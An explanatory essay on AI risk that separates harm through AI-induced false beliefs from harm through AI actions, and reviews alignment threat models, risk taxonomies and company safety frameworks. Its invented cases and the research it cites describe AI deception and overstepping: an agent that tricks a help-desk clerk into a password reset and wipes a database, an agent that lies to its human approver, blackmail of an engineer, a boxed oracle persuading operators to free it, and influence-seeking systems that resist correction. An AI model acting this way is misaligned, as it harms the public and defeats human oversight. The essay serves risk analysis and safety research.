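# Harms from AI-induced false beliefs compared with harms from AI actions

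## What separates harm through false belief from harm through AI action?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm directly, for example by running code, moving money or controlling equipment. It can also cause harm indirectly, when its output leads people to believe something false and they act on that belief. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, need a way to tell these two kinds of harm apart before they can decide how much attention each deserves.

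Suppose a river is rising above a small town. Residents ask a chatbot whether they should leave, and the chatbot, relying on an outdated forecast, says the water will peak well below the top of the flood wall. They stay, and several drown. Now suppose everyone has read an accurate forecast, but an AI agent runs the dam upstream. (An agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools or machinery.) The agent misreads a sensor and opens the gates, causing a similar flood in the town.

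The chatbot caused harm through the **belief pathway**, in which AI output gives people a false belief and the harm comes from what they then decide or fail to do. The dam agent caused harm through the **action pathway**, in which an AI system does the damage itself. A **mixed case** requires both a deceived person and an action by an AI system. The dam case would be mixed if the agent needed an engineer's approval to open the gates and got it by reporting a false reservoir level.

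In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) drew a similar distinction between language agents, which can only produce text, and delegate agents, which act in the world on a person's behalf. They acknowledged that the line is fuzzy, since anyone can connect a text output to a machine. Unlike the two pathways, their distinction classifies systems rather than harms, which matters when one system can cause harm through both. For example, an agent that operates a dam can also write a false status report about it.

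### The sorting test

One question does most of the sorting: if everyone who acted had known the truth, would the harm still have happened? Residents who knew the real forecast would have left, so the chatbot case belongs to the belief pathway. The dam agent would have opened the gates whatever the residents knew. (The agent did work from a false reading, but the beliefs at issue are people's. A wrong value inside a program is a fault in the program.)

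For this question, "knowing the truth" has to mean correcting the false beliefs that AI output produced, not giving people foresight. An engineer who had known that the agent was about to fail would have switched it off, so if foresight counted, almost every accident in history could be blamed on somebody's ignorance.

Knowing the truth would also have prevented the harm in mixed cases, so they need a second question: would the harm still have happened if the AI system had been able to produce only words, sounds and images? Four more invented cases show how the two questions work together.

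- **The video call.** An accounts clerk takes a call from the finance director and pays a large invoice. The director on the screen is a deepfake, AI-generated video of a person saying things that person never said, and the money goes to thieves.
- **The insulin order.** A hospital's purchasing agent confuses two product codes and cancels the standing order for insulin. Stocks run out over a holiday weekend.
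- **The password.** An AI agent has no access to a payroll database. It writes to a help-desk clerk in the name of an employee who can't log in, the clerk resets the password, and the agent enters the database and wipes it.
- **The garden.** A man asks a chatbot which common plants are poisonous, gets a correct answer and poisons a relative.

| Case | Harm if people had known the truth? | Harm if the AI could only produce output? | Result |
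|---|---|---|---|
| Video call | No | Yes | Belief pathway |
| Insulin order | Yes | No | Action pathway |
| Password | No | No | Mixed case |
| Garden | Yes | Yes | Neither |

The garden case is a reminder that some harm follows neither pathway. Accurate help for a person with bad aims is one example, and it makes up a large part of the debate on AI risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as one where a human intends the harm and a capable model makes it easier. Subtracting the harm of one pathway from the total therefore doesn't give the harm of the other.

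The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the reporting of serious AI incidents, already uses similar reasoning. It counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened in that form without it, and it includes indirect causes. In one of its examples, an AI system misreads a medical image and so leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis, which means the harm comes through a false belief. The Commission's test checks whether AI was a cause by considering what would have happened without the AI failure. The sorting test then identifies the route the harm took by considering what would have happened with the same AI output but without the false belief. Applying the Commission's test first also excludes false beliefs that AI did nothing to produce.

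### Three origins of a false belief

AI output can mislead people because the model made an error, a person used AI to deceive them, or the AI system itself deceived them.

Model error includes hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement as fact without anyone intending it. The flood chatbot has a real parallel. During the Pacific tsunami alert of July 2025, the chatbot Grok repeatedly gave users the false message that Hawaii's warning was over, according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). That was a model error, whereas people chose to post the AI-generated footage of giant waves that was filling social media at the same time. Beaty (2025) reports in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* that many of these clips drew millions of views.

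Errors do harm only when someone relies on them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes that more likely. Fraud can work without this bias. The clerk on the video call, for example, trusted the finance director and did not know that a machine was involved.

AI deception is harder to define, because nobody knows how to establish that a program intends anything. Kenton and colleagues got round this by borrowing from the study of animal signals. On their definition an AI system deceives a person when:

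1. the person registers a signal Y from the system, or the system withholds a signal;
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and that would be appropriate if Y meant X;
3. X is not the case.

"Benefit" here can simply mean a higher score on whatever the training process rewards. This clause separates deception from error, since a false statement that gains the system nothing is only a mistake. Kenton and colleagues drew the line there because developers may never remove every error, but they can change what a system gains from being believed. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), likewise require no intent, only that a system systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The later survey *AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception by its effects, as false beliefs that lead people to act in ways that benefit the system.

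In practice, error and deception can be hard to distinguish. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. This did not require a plan to deceive, yet the false beliefs were tied to the reward. Someone who saw only one of those wrong answers could not have told it from an ordinary mistake.

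Of the three origins, only AI deception requires a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The flood chatbot had the intended aim of answering a question about the flood, but did it badly. The deepfake software did exactly what its user, a thief, wanted. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the same distinctions for AI risk in general. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while mistakes involve no adversary. If that is right, completely solving misalignment would not prevent the harms from the flood chatbot or the deepfake.

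The conclusion depends on the definition of "misaligned". Bengio and colleagues apply the word to an early chatbot because it produced threats that nobody intended, and in that loose sense a hallucination is misalignment too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reserves the word for systems that knowingly, broadly understood, cause harm against the developer's intent. The narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues the right goal and fails.

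### Terms for comparing risks

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could come about. Chin divides this account into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For the town, the hazard is a chatbot that answers flood questions from old data, the event is that residents stay, and the consequence is that they drown. Chin prefers "risk modelling" because "threat" implies somebody who threatens. This objection has some force for harm through false belief, where a model error can kill people without any attacker.

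A risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms from AI into categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, for instance, collects more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The flood chatbot fits its subdomain for false or misleading information, and the deepfake call fits the one for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The dam agent belongs under lack of capability or robustness. The password case would fall under AI that pursues its own goals if the agent had an aim that nobody gave it. A threat model, unlike a taxonomy, must explain how one event leads to another.

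Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. It is only partly the extreme end of the action pathway, because Bengio and colleagues list deception and persuasion among the capabilities that could bring it about, which makes many such scenarios mixed cases. Definitions also differ over what humans must lose and what AI systems must do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), starts from humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that people can lose control through AI disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. On that view, the belief pathway might also lead to loss of control, for example if false reports left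 a government unable to tell what was happening in its own country.

Tail risk is the small chance of an outcome far worse than the usual ones. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control in nearly those terms, as uncertain in likelihood and possibly extreme in severity. Some invented numbers show why this makes the pathways hard to compare. Let one kind of AI error kill 100 people every year, and let another kind of failure have a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing 10 million. The average toll is the same:

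$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 10{,}000{,}000 = 100 \text{ deaths per year}$$

Thirty years of records would show about 3,000 deaths from the common error and, with a probability of about 99.97%, none from the rare failure, so counting past harm can't settle a comparison like this. Near misses, which are events that would have caused serious harm had someone or something not stopped them in time, help a little because they usually outnumber disasters.

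### Where the test gives unclear answers

Most harms have several causes. The flooded town may also have had a broken siren and a single road out, in which case knowing the truth would have saved only some residents. It then makes more sense to ask how much of the harm the truth would have prevented than whether it would have prevented the harm. Chin points to the theory of "normal accidents", according to which small failures in complex, tightly linked systems combine into disasters even though each part seems to work as intended.

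Duplicate causes are a bigger problem. Suppose a human forecaster on local radio made the same mistake as the chatbot. The residents would have stayed even if either one had been absent, so under the Commission's rule neither caused the harm. The sorting test works slightly better because it corrects the belief wherever it came from, but it can't show how much of the blame belongs to AI.

A true statement can do the same damage as a false one. A chatbot might correctly answer that the river is falling at the upstream gauge but omit that the dam will release water at midnight. The definition from Kenton and colleagues covers this case because the falsehood lies in X, what the person takes the signal to mean, and the signal itself can be accurate. "The truth" in the sorting test therefore has to mean whatever bore on the decision.

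Harm through false belief can involve an omission by the person or by the AI system. The residents' fatal choice was to do nothing, and another of the Commission's examples is a doctor who misses a condition because an AI system has wrongly classed the patient as low risk. An AI system can also mislead by staying silent. Kenton and colleagues added withheld signals to their definition because people expect an AI assistant to cooperate with them. Without some limit, everything a program left out would count as misleading. A reasonable limit is to count silence as misleading only when the person had grounds to think it meant there was nothing to report.

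The two questions don't account for pressure. Kenton and colleagues count it as manipulation when an AI system penalizes a person for not doing what it says. An engineer whom an AI system blackmails into opening a dam's gates may believe nothing false, and the system has only written messages. The two questions put this case in the same row as the poisoner, which seems wrong, so such cases are better counted separately.

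### Different evidence, different defences

Sorting harms by pathway matters because a safeguard for one pathway can be useless on the other. Bengio and colleagues report that, to reduce hallucinations, developers have a model look up documents in an outside database before it answers, or train it further for factual accuracy. For agents, they discuss monitoring the tools an agent uses and testing it in a sandbox, a closed environment where its actions can't affect the outside world. Agents need these safeguards because people have fewer chances to step in before the damage happens. A sandbox would not have helped the residents, who needed a correct forecast or a working siren. A rule that staff call the director back on a known number would have protected the accounts clerk without a better model.

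The two kinds of harm also require different evidence. Engineers can test the dam agent on a simulated reservoir, count how often it opens the gates, and check its logs to see what it did. They can count the chatbot's false answers with a benchmark, but the harm also depends on how many residents believe the answer and what they would have done without it. Measuring that requires studies of people, including a comparison group that got correct information or none.

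Cases that involve both a false belief and an AI action need defences against both. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends that developers include defences from each risk area when a scenario combines several. The usual safeguard for an agent is to have a person approve its actions. This works well if the agent misreads a sensor, but badly if the agent gives that person a false reading. An engineer who has to approve opening the gates therefore needs a water gauge that the agent can't alter.

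## Do alignment threat models leave out harm that runs through belief?

Alignment threat models have included false belief from the start. But in most of them, a misaligned system misleads people to gain power, and the disaster follows when it uses that power. Ordinary AI mistakes that people believe and act on get far less attention. Whether the threat models therefore underestimate the harm from false belief depends largely on how far such mistakes can spread before anyone corrects them, and on whether one of them could start something as destructive as a war.

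### From oracles to influence-seeking systems

One early idea for making a very capable AI system safe was to let it act in the world only by answering questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined such a system, which they called an Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, might have flawed goals, and they found that it would be hard to control even with this restriction.

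An oracle only produces output, so it can't cause harm through the action pathway. If its goals are flawed, it has to pursue them through the people who read its answers, for example by convincing an operator that it needs an internet connection. False belief is then a step towards AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of society. The flood chatbot is also an oracle in a limited sense, but its problem was old data rather than a flawed goal.

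An oracle can also do harm with an answer that comes true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that developers who score an oracle on predictive accuracy give it an incentive to make the world more predictable.

Suppose investors trust an AI oracle that forecasts a fall in share prices. They sell, and the selling makes the forecast correct. This case doesn't fit the belief pathway as defined here, because the investors' belief turned out to be true, but the harm still came from people acting on an AI system's answer.

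*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways AI could go wrong without one powerful system taking everybody by surprise. In the first, the problem starts with a limit of trial and error. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find out which ones get Bob to vote for Alice. It is harder to learn this way how to help Bob work out whether he should vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is very good at reaching measurable goals, so institutions that use it will drift towards stand-ins for what they really want. Police forces will raise the public's sense of security by hiding their own failures. Advisers will manipulate investors who want to do good into thinking they have done it. Eventually people won't understand enough of the world to steer it, and they may never agree that something has gone wrong.

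In this scenario, false beliefs are part of the harm and also the way people lose control. This can happen without the AI systems plotting anything, as long as they keep getting better at producing good measurements, much like the systems that human feedback made more convincing but no more correct.

In Christiano's second story, training produces some systems that seek influence, because performing well is a good way to gain it. These systems look useful and harmless for as long as that helps them gain influence. Then, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems fail, the disruption pushes others into conditions their training never covered, and the failures spread. People's misplaced trust contributes to this disaster, but most of the damage comes from the systems' actions.

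### Persuasion as a danger of its own

In online essays of 2020 and 2021, some alignment researchers began to treat persuasive AI as a danger even without a takeover. They had in mind recommendation feeds, chatbots that millions of people use every day, and software that coaches a person on how to persuade a particular target. They mostly worried about a modest decline in how well societies reason together, rather than AI driving the world insane. They thought even that decline would make societies slower to notice problems with AI and more prone to revolutions, terrorism and world war. It could also bring forward the date that matters most, the day it becomes too late to prevent a takeover, which may come well before the takeover itself.

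Part of the argument was that strong persuasion might arrive years before any system could seize power. A system can learn within minutes whether it has persuaded someone, while learning to carry out a plan over several months takes much longer and gives much less feedback. At worst, strong persuasion would lead to a stable dictatorship, or to groups so locked into their ideologies that they could no longer cooperate. In this argument, false belief is the main harm and also a risk factor for other disasters.

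The same researchers had doubts. They reasoned that people have always had to deal with manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy tricks that work on a stranger in a short conversation. Earlier alarms about social media also seemed overblown to them. One rough estimate put the persuasion problem at about a tenth of the size of more standard alignment failure. By the same estimate, though, perhaps a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios would include persuasion on the scale of a whole society, and nearly all would include some deception. Harm through belief therefore looks much larger if one counts every case that depends on it, rather than only the cases where belief does the harm alone.

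The double role also appears in more recent work. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, connects AI influence with reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories, and also describes it as a step towards other harms, such as loss of control. However, its definition of deception covers only cases where a model misinforms a user deliberately and strategically, so it would exclude hallucinations.

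### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative risk gives false belief a larger role. A decisive risk is a single abrupt catastrophe, with AI takeover as the standard example. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that interact and weaken society until it can't withstand the next shock. False belief mostly helps set up a decisive catastrophe, but it can itself be one of the harms that weaken society in an accumulative one.

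In a related account, *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that AI will cause a number of distinct harms and that these will make each other worse, so their combined effect will be much worse than the sum of their separate effects. The total could be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but a permanent dictatorship would also count. Bales starts by assuming that no single actor dominates the world and that no AI agent has limitless ambitions, so the harms can begin without a misaligned AI orchestrating them.

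Bales counts AI-generated disinformation among the original harms, alongside cyberattacks, accidents, unemployment and several others. Disinformation also worsens the other harms by damaging the epistemic environment, Bales's term for the conditions under which people find out what is true. People who hold false beliefs, or who no longer trust reliable sources, find it harder to agree on what is wrong and what to do about it. Unrest over inequality, exhausted institutions and a wealthy elite that doesn't feel the damage have similar effects. Bales also sketches a loop in which disinformation harms the economy, unemployment leaves people alienated, and alienated people become easier to misinform.

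From there, Bales sees three ways to an existential catastrophe. A small group could gain extreme power, people could hand over so many decisions that nobody directs society any more, or AI systems could seize power from a society too disorganised to stop them. False belief contributes to all three by making it harder for people to step in, but it doesn't cause any of them alone. Even Bales doesn't treat plain error as a separate category. The paper discusses false beliefs mainly under disinformation, a form of misuse, and its examples of accidents are car crashes, blackouts and hospital shutdowns.

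*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats false belief as a challenge in its own right. It mainly argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, leaving people little time for each of the many hard decisions that would follow. Its list of challenges includes "epistemic disruption" alongside AI takeover, new weapons and the concentration of power. One worry is that AI could give anybody the equivalent of an army of skilled lobbyists to argue for a falsehood. Another is that AI could help harmful ideologies spread by searching for the versions people are most likely to pass on.

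A third worry is that people who know how persuasive AI has become might stop listening to good arguments as well as bad ones. If the residents of the flooded town had received a correct warning but dismissed it as fake, they would still have died because of a false belief. AI-generated fakes would have contributed to that belief, even though none of the fakes were about the flood. Despite these worries, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI's overall effect on human reasoning to be positive.

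### Reasons to suspect an undercount

A threat model that starts with an AI system pursuing the wrong goal will miss the flood chatbot, because a system can make errors without being misaligned. Broader definitions of deception could include it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) considers counting as AI deception any case in which a system's outputs are false or lead to false beliefs, whether or not the system intends to mislead. That would remove the distinction Kenton and colleagues drew between deception and error.

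Alignment researchers can reply that leaving out error is a choice of scope, since doctors, courts and product-safety regulators already deal with bad information, and developers have commercial reasons to make their models more accurate. This seems to justify the field's division of labour, but not the use of alignment threat models to rank all the dangers from AI. Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee less harm, because people check a system less as it improves. Suppose people base 1 million decisions a year on a model's unchecked answers, and 1% of those answers are wrong, leading to 10,000 bad decisions. If the error rate falls to 0.1% but the number of unchecked decisions grows to 20 million, there will be 20,000 bad decisions.

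Shared models could also turn scattered errors into simultaneous ones. Let ten national health agencies assess the same drug, each with a 1% chance of wrongly calling it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten get it wrong is

$$0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$$

or 1 in 100 billion billion. If all ten rely on one model and accept its answer, the chance is 1%. The average number of wrong agencies is the same in both cases, one for every ten drugs, so a simple count of errors would show no difference. What changes is the chance that no agency is left to contradict the others. Christiano describes automated systems that fail together in this way, and the same could happen to systems that only give advice.

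Real agencies would share fewer errors, because they would phrase their questions differently, add their own data and ask their own experts. Even if only a tenth of the errors were common to all ten agencies, though, they would still all be wrong about once in 1,000 drugs. A better reply is that a shared error is easier to repair, since one correction reaches everybody who uses the model. But the correction has to come before the agencies make a decision they can't reverse, and the agency that would normally have noticed the problem may be using the same model. The argument is sound, but its practical importance depends on how often institutions use the same model for the same decision without an independent check, which can't be estimated from invented numbers.

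Bales makes the most far-reaching argument, which is that false beliefs weaken a society's ability to deal with its other problems. Suppose AI-generated rumours delay the response to an epidemic, and 50,000 people die instead of the 20,000 who would have died with a prompt response. Most people would attribute all the deaths to the disease. Under the sorting test, 30,000 of them also count towards the belief pathway, because they would not have happened if people had believed the truth.

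If a threat model for epidemics already includes those 30,000 deaths, counting them again under false belief inflates the total, and Bales warns against such double counting. Bales also deliberately sets aside the ways AI might help, because the aim is to understand how things could go badly wrong. The argument therefore shows that AI-induced false beliefs could multiply other harms, but not that AI makes societies worse at solving problems overall, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to doubt that it does.

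### Reasons to think the weighting is right

Harm from mistakes tends to be limited because people correct them. A doctor who follows bad advice sees that the patient isn't recovering, and a company that relies on a false forecast loses money and stops using it. A misaligned agent, by contrast, may resist correction.

This is true where people get clear, early feedback. Historical falsehoods show how badly correction can work without such feedback. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts that the false belief that Jews murdered Christians for ritual purposes lasted for centuries, and that belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. These cases didn't involve AI, but they show that a deadly belief can survive for a long time if it does its believers little harm. In Christiano's first story, the feedback itself also becomes misleading, because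 the police have learned to improve the crime figures that should alarm the public.

Correction also takes time. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations over the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The residents of the flooded town had even less time and no chance to learn from the result.

Another argument for the present weighting is that error has no adversary behind it. Suppose three independent checks each miss one falsehood in ten. A random error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all three. An adversary who tries 1,000 different falsehoods has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, even without learning anything from the failures:

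$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

A chatbot with millions of users also produces thousands of errors, though, so volume alone can cause some of the harm an adversary would. But most of the errors that go uncaught will be trivial, such as a wrong opening time, while an adversary chooses the falsehood that does the most damage. This seems a good reason to fear a falsehood from a deceptive system more than one from an unreliable system.

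The "no adversary" argument is strong for a hallucinated flood forecast but weak for some other sources of false belief. Human fraudsters and propagandists are adversaries, and they adapt. Training that rewards convincing answers can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to deceive.

The last argument is that harm from capable agents may be permanent. After an ordinary accident or conflict, people can rebuild and change the rules. Christiano argues that the breakdown in the second story is different because it would leave behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably couldn't get rid of. A false belief leaves nothing comparable behind. If alignment researchers want to prevent harm that humanity can never recover from, they have good reason to concentrate on capable agents.

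The main reply is that people already control things that could do permanent damage, so a false belief could lead to permanent harm even if people later stopped believing it. Bales mentions that a weakened society might be more vulnerable to nuclear war and pandemics. A dictatorship with automated police and armies could also entrench a falsehood after the people who first believed it had died. Still, survivors of a nuclear war might rebuild, and a dictatorship might fall. A capable AI agent that keeps working to hold its power is a clearer example of permanent harm.

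### How the tail changes the ranking

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much the comparison depends on rare disasters. Suppose everyday false beliefs from AI kill 1,000 people every year, and an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a billion. Each then causes an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a nuclear war that kills a billion people and starts because people believed something false that AI had told them, the average for false beliefs rises to 11,000 deaths a year.

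| Invented scenario | Pathway | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday false beliefs | Belief | Certain | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disaster caused by an AI agent | Action | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
| Nuclear war through false belief | Belief | 1 in 100,000 | 1 billion | 10,000 |

The belief pathway now averages 11,000 deaths a year, compared with 1,000 for the action pathway. Even a one-in-a-million chance of war would have broken the tie by adding another 1,000 deaths a year to the belief pathway's average.

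The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a guess, but one can at least see what goes into it. The world has had more than one nuclear close call per decade, going by the historical comparison in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In one of them, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet officer Vasily Arkhipov dissuaded a submarine captain from launching a nuclear torpedo. The captain wrongly believed that war had broken out. Take one such event every ten years, a 1% chance that AI output produced the false belief, and a 1% chance that nobody stops the launch and it leads to full-scale war:

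$$0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the two 1% figures. If each were ten times smaller, the war would add only 100 deaths a year, which hardly changes the comparison. The estimate for the action pathway is just as sensitive to the assumed probability. If an AI agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year, about nine times the total for false belief. Anyone who thinks a takeover is fairly likely can accept every other number in the table and still rank the action pathway first.

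Counting deaths also ignores whether humanity could recover. In the table, the war is ten times as likely as the agent's disaster. If only permanent collapse matters, the belief pathway still ranks higher as long as the war, if it happened, would be more than a tenth as likely as the agent's disaster to cause one. Someone who puts that chance at 50% for the agent's disaster and 1% for the war would rank the agent's disaster higher. The two sides could therefore agree about how often AI misleads people and still disagree about priorities because they disagree about whether humanity would recover.

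These figures also leave out any false beliefs that AI helps people correct. Using the same invented numbers, 99 out of 100 nuclear close calls have nothing to do with AI output, and together they create about a 1 in 1,000 chance of war each year. An AI tool that prevented one in a hundred of those wars would save roughly as many lives as AI-induced war would take. Knowing that the belief pathway is large is therefore not enough to decide whether a military should keep AI out of its warning systems.

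## How do risk taxonomies and company safety frameworks weight false beliefs?

Nobody knows the probabilities needed to tell whether false beliefs or AI actions are the greater risk, but researchers and companies still have to decide which risks to write about, guard against and spend money on. The weight they give a risk can mean how often their documents mention it, whether it has a threshold that obliges somebody to act, or how much effort goes into reducing it. A company might mention false beliefs often but set no such threshold for them and put little effort into reducing the risk.

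### Mentions in the AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository makes it possible to count how often many earlier lists of AI risks mention a given risk. To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched academic databases, which returned more than 17,000 records, and selected documents using rules fixed in advance. They then asked the people who had written those documents for further suggestions and followed citations in both directions. By 2024 they had 43 frameworks, from which they copied more than 700 risks into a database, with quotations and page numbers.

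To sort the risks, they started with the existing classification that fitted best and changed its categories until every risk fitted. They recorded each risk as its source presented it, without adding their own interpretation.

MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) published the 2024 shares. Slattery and colleagues later updated them to cover 65 frameworks containing 1,612 risks.

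| Domain | Share of 43 frameworks | Share of 65 frameworks | Share of 1,612 risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 76% | 75% | 26% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 41% | 49% | 7% |

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) added nine more frameworks, for a total of 74. They can't have reversed the order, provided the earlier frameworks kept their classifications. In the 65-framework version, about 30 frameworks covered misinformation and about 49 covered system safety. If all nine additions covered misinformation and none covered system safety, the shares would be

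$$\frac{30+9}{74} \approx 53\% \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{49}{74} \approx 66\%$$

The nine additions were mixed. One of them, Chin's framework, models six catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, but has no separate entry for misinformation. Two of the others start from records of real incidents.

The gap looks much larger in the last column of the table, where system safety has more than six times as many entries as misinformation. Much of this difference comes from how the repository defines its domains. Its misinformation domain covers only inadvertent false statements and personalised content that leaves people without a shared understanding of reality. The repository classifies fraud under malicious actors and overreliance under human-computer interaction. Its system safety domain also includes opaque decision-making and the welfare of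 AI systems, neither of which is a case of an AI system doing damage.

Regrouping the subdomains gives a fairer comparison, though still a rough one:

| Closest to the belief pathway | Share of risks | Closest to the action pathway | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 3% | Lack of capability or robustness | 9% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 1% | AI pursuing its own goals | 7% |
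| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | Multi-agent risks | 3% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | | |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | | |
| Total | 19% | Total | 19% |

The exact tie is a coincidence, and both totals are too high. The belief side includes surveillance, plagiarism and emotional dependence on a chatbot, which need not involve a false belief. The action side includes lack of robustness, which covers errors such as a misread medical scan that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. The action side also leaves out two subdomains that are hard to place. "Dangerous capabilities" (4%) combines persuasion with weapons development, and cyberattacks and weapons (5%) mostly concerns people who misuse AI. Adding both would raise the action side to 28%, about one and a half times the belief side. On this count, researchers mention the action pathway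 at most somewhat more often than the belief pathway.

Only 3% of the entries, about 50 out of 1,612, concern false or misleading information that AI produces inadvertently. This risk is mentioned in 37% of the frameworks, while 51% mention disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale. Researchers who write about false beliefs therefore seem to consider propaganda more often than inadvertent errors, such as a chatbot giving an outdated forecast.

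The repository also sorts risks by cause, but this doesn't separate the pathways. It records whether a human or an AI system made the decision behind the harm, whether the outcome was intended, and whether it happened before or after release. The flood chatbot and the dam agent would both be classified as AI, unintentional and after release, even though the chatbot did its damage through what residents believed.

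Laws and policies emphasize different risks from researchers' lists. MIT used a language model to rate about 1,000 governance documents against the same subdomains. Security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency had the widest coverage, while AI welfare and multi-agent risks were among the five least covered. Both misinformation subdomains ranked in between. The ranking is approximate because most of the documents were American, many were only proposals, and the model tended to count a risk as covered when a document merely used governance language.

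A more basic limit of counting mentions is that a passing reference counts as much as a likely catastrophe. The count measures what people thought worth listing, which may not match the harms that have occurred or will occur.

### One kind of harm under three headings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and harm through false belief appears in all three. Bengio and colleagues put manipulation and AI-generated scams under malicious use. They class fabricated information as a malfunction because it is a reliability problem, and automation bias as a systemic risk because it threatens human autonomy.

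Page counts give a rough idea of how this affects the total. Loss of control gets about eight pages, more than any other single risk. Manipulation gets seven, AI-generated content and crime five, reliability five, and human autonomy seven. These four sections fill 24 of the roughly 51 pages on particular risks. Far fewer than 24 pages are about false beliefs, since the sections also cover subjects such as non-consensual sexual imagery and agents that fail at their tasks. Still, the page counts don't suggest that the report neglects the belief pathway.

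It makes sense to divide the material this way, rather than put false beliefs in a single chapter, because the problems need different people to solve them. Detectives can pursue a fraudster, engineers can make a model more accurate, and a hospital can train its doctors to check a model's advice. But the division makes it easy to miss how the problems combine. The residents drowned because the chatbot was wrong and because they trusted it. A reader would have to read the sections on reliability and autonomy together to see how dangerous that combination is.

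Loss of control has its own heading, but harms from false beliefs are split among other headings, so comparing headings doesn't show their total. Adding the parts together could count some harms twice, such as a scam that succeeds through automation bias.

The report's focus may matter more than its headings. Bengio and colleagues narrowed this edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. An old, cheap chatbot that gives millions of people poor advice is far from that frontier, even if it does more harm than a new model with few users.

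### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

A company safety framework sets capability levels for its models and describes what the company must do when a model reaches one. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most of the commitments were voluntary.

The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a risk category. A model would have reached the highest threshold if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, according to the framework text quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

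OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and the ability of AI to improve itself. A capability has to create a risk that meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible causal route to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability behind it.
3. The harm could be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
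4. The risk is new, in that nobody could bring about the same outcome at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI said that persuasion risks didn't fit these criteria and that many of them needed societal solutions, but it didn't say which criterion they failed. Their novelty is debatable, because propaganda is much older than 2021 but a personal propagandist for every voter would be new. They are also difficult to measure, because persuading volunteers in an experiment is weak evidence that a model could cause thousands of deaths.

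Mowshowitz thinks the last criterion explains the decision because OpenAI regards the harm from persuasion as "mundane and reversible", though Mowshowitz doesn't expect that harm to stay that way. This explanation is plausible, but even now the criterion doesn't exclude every harm from false beliefs. It excludes harms that people can undo, and correcting the flood forecast would not have brought the residents back.

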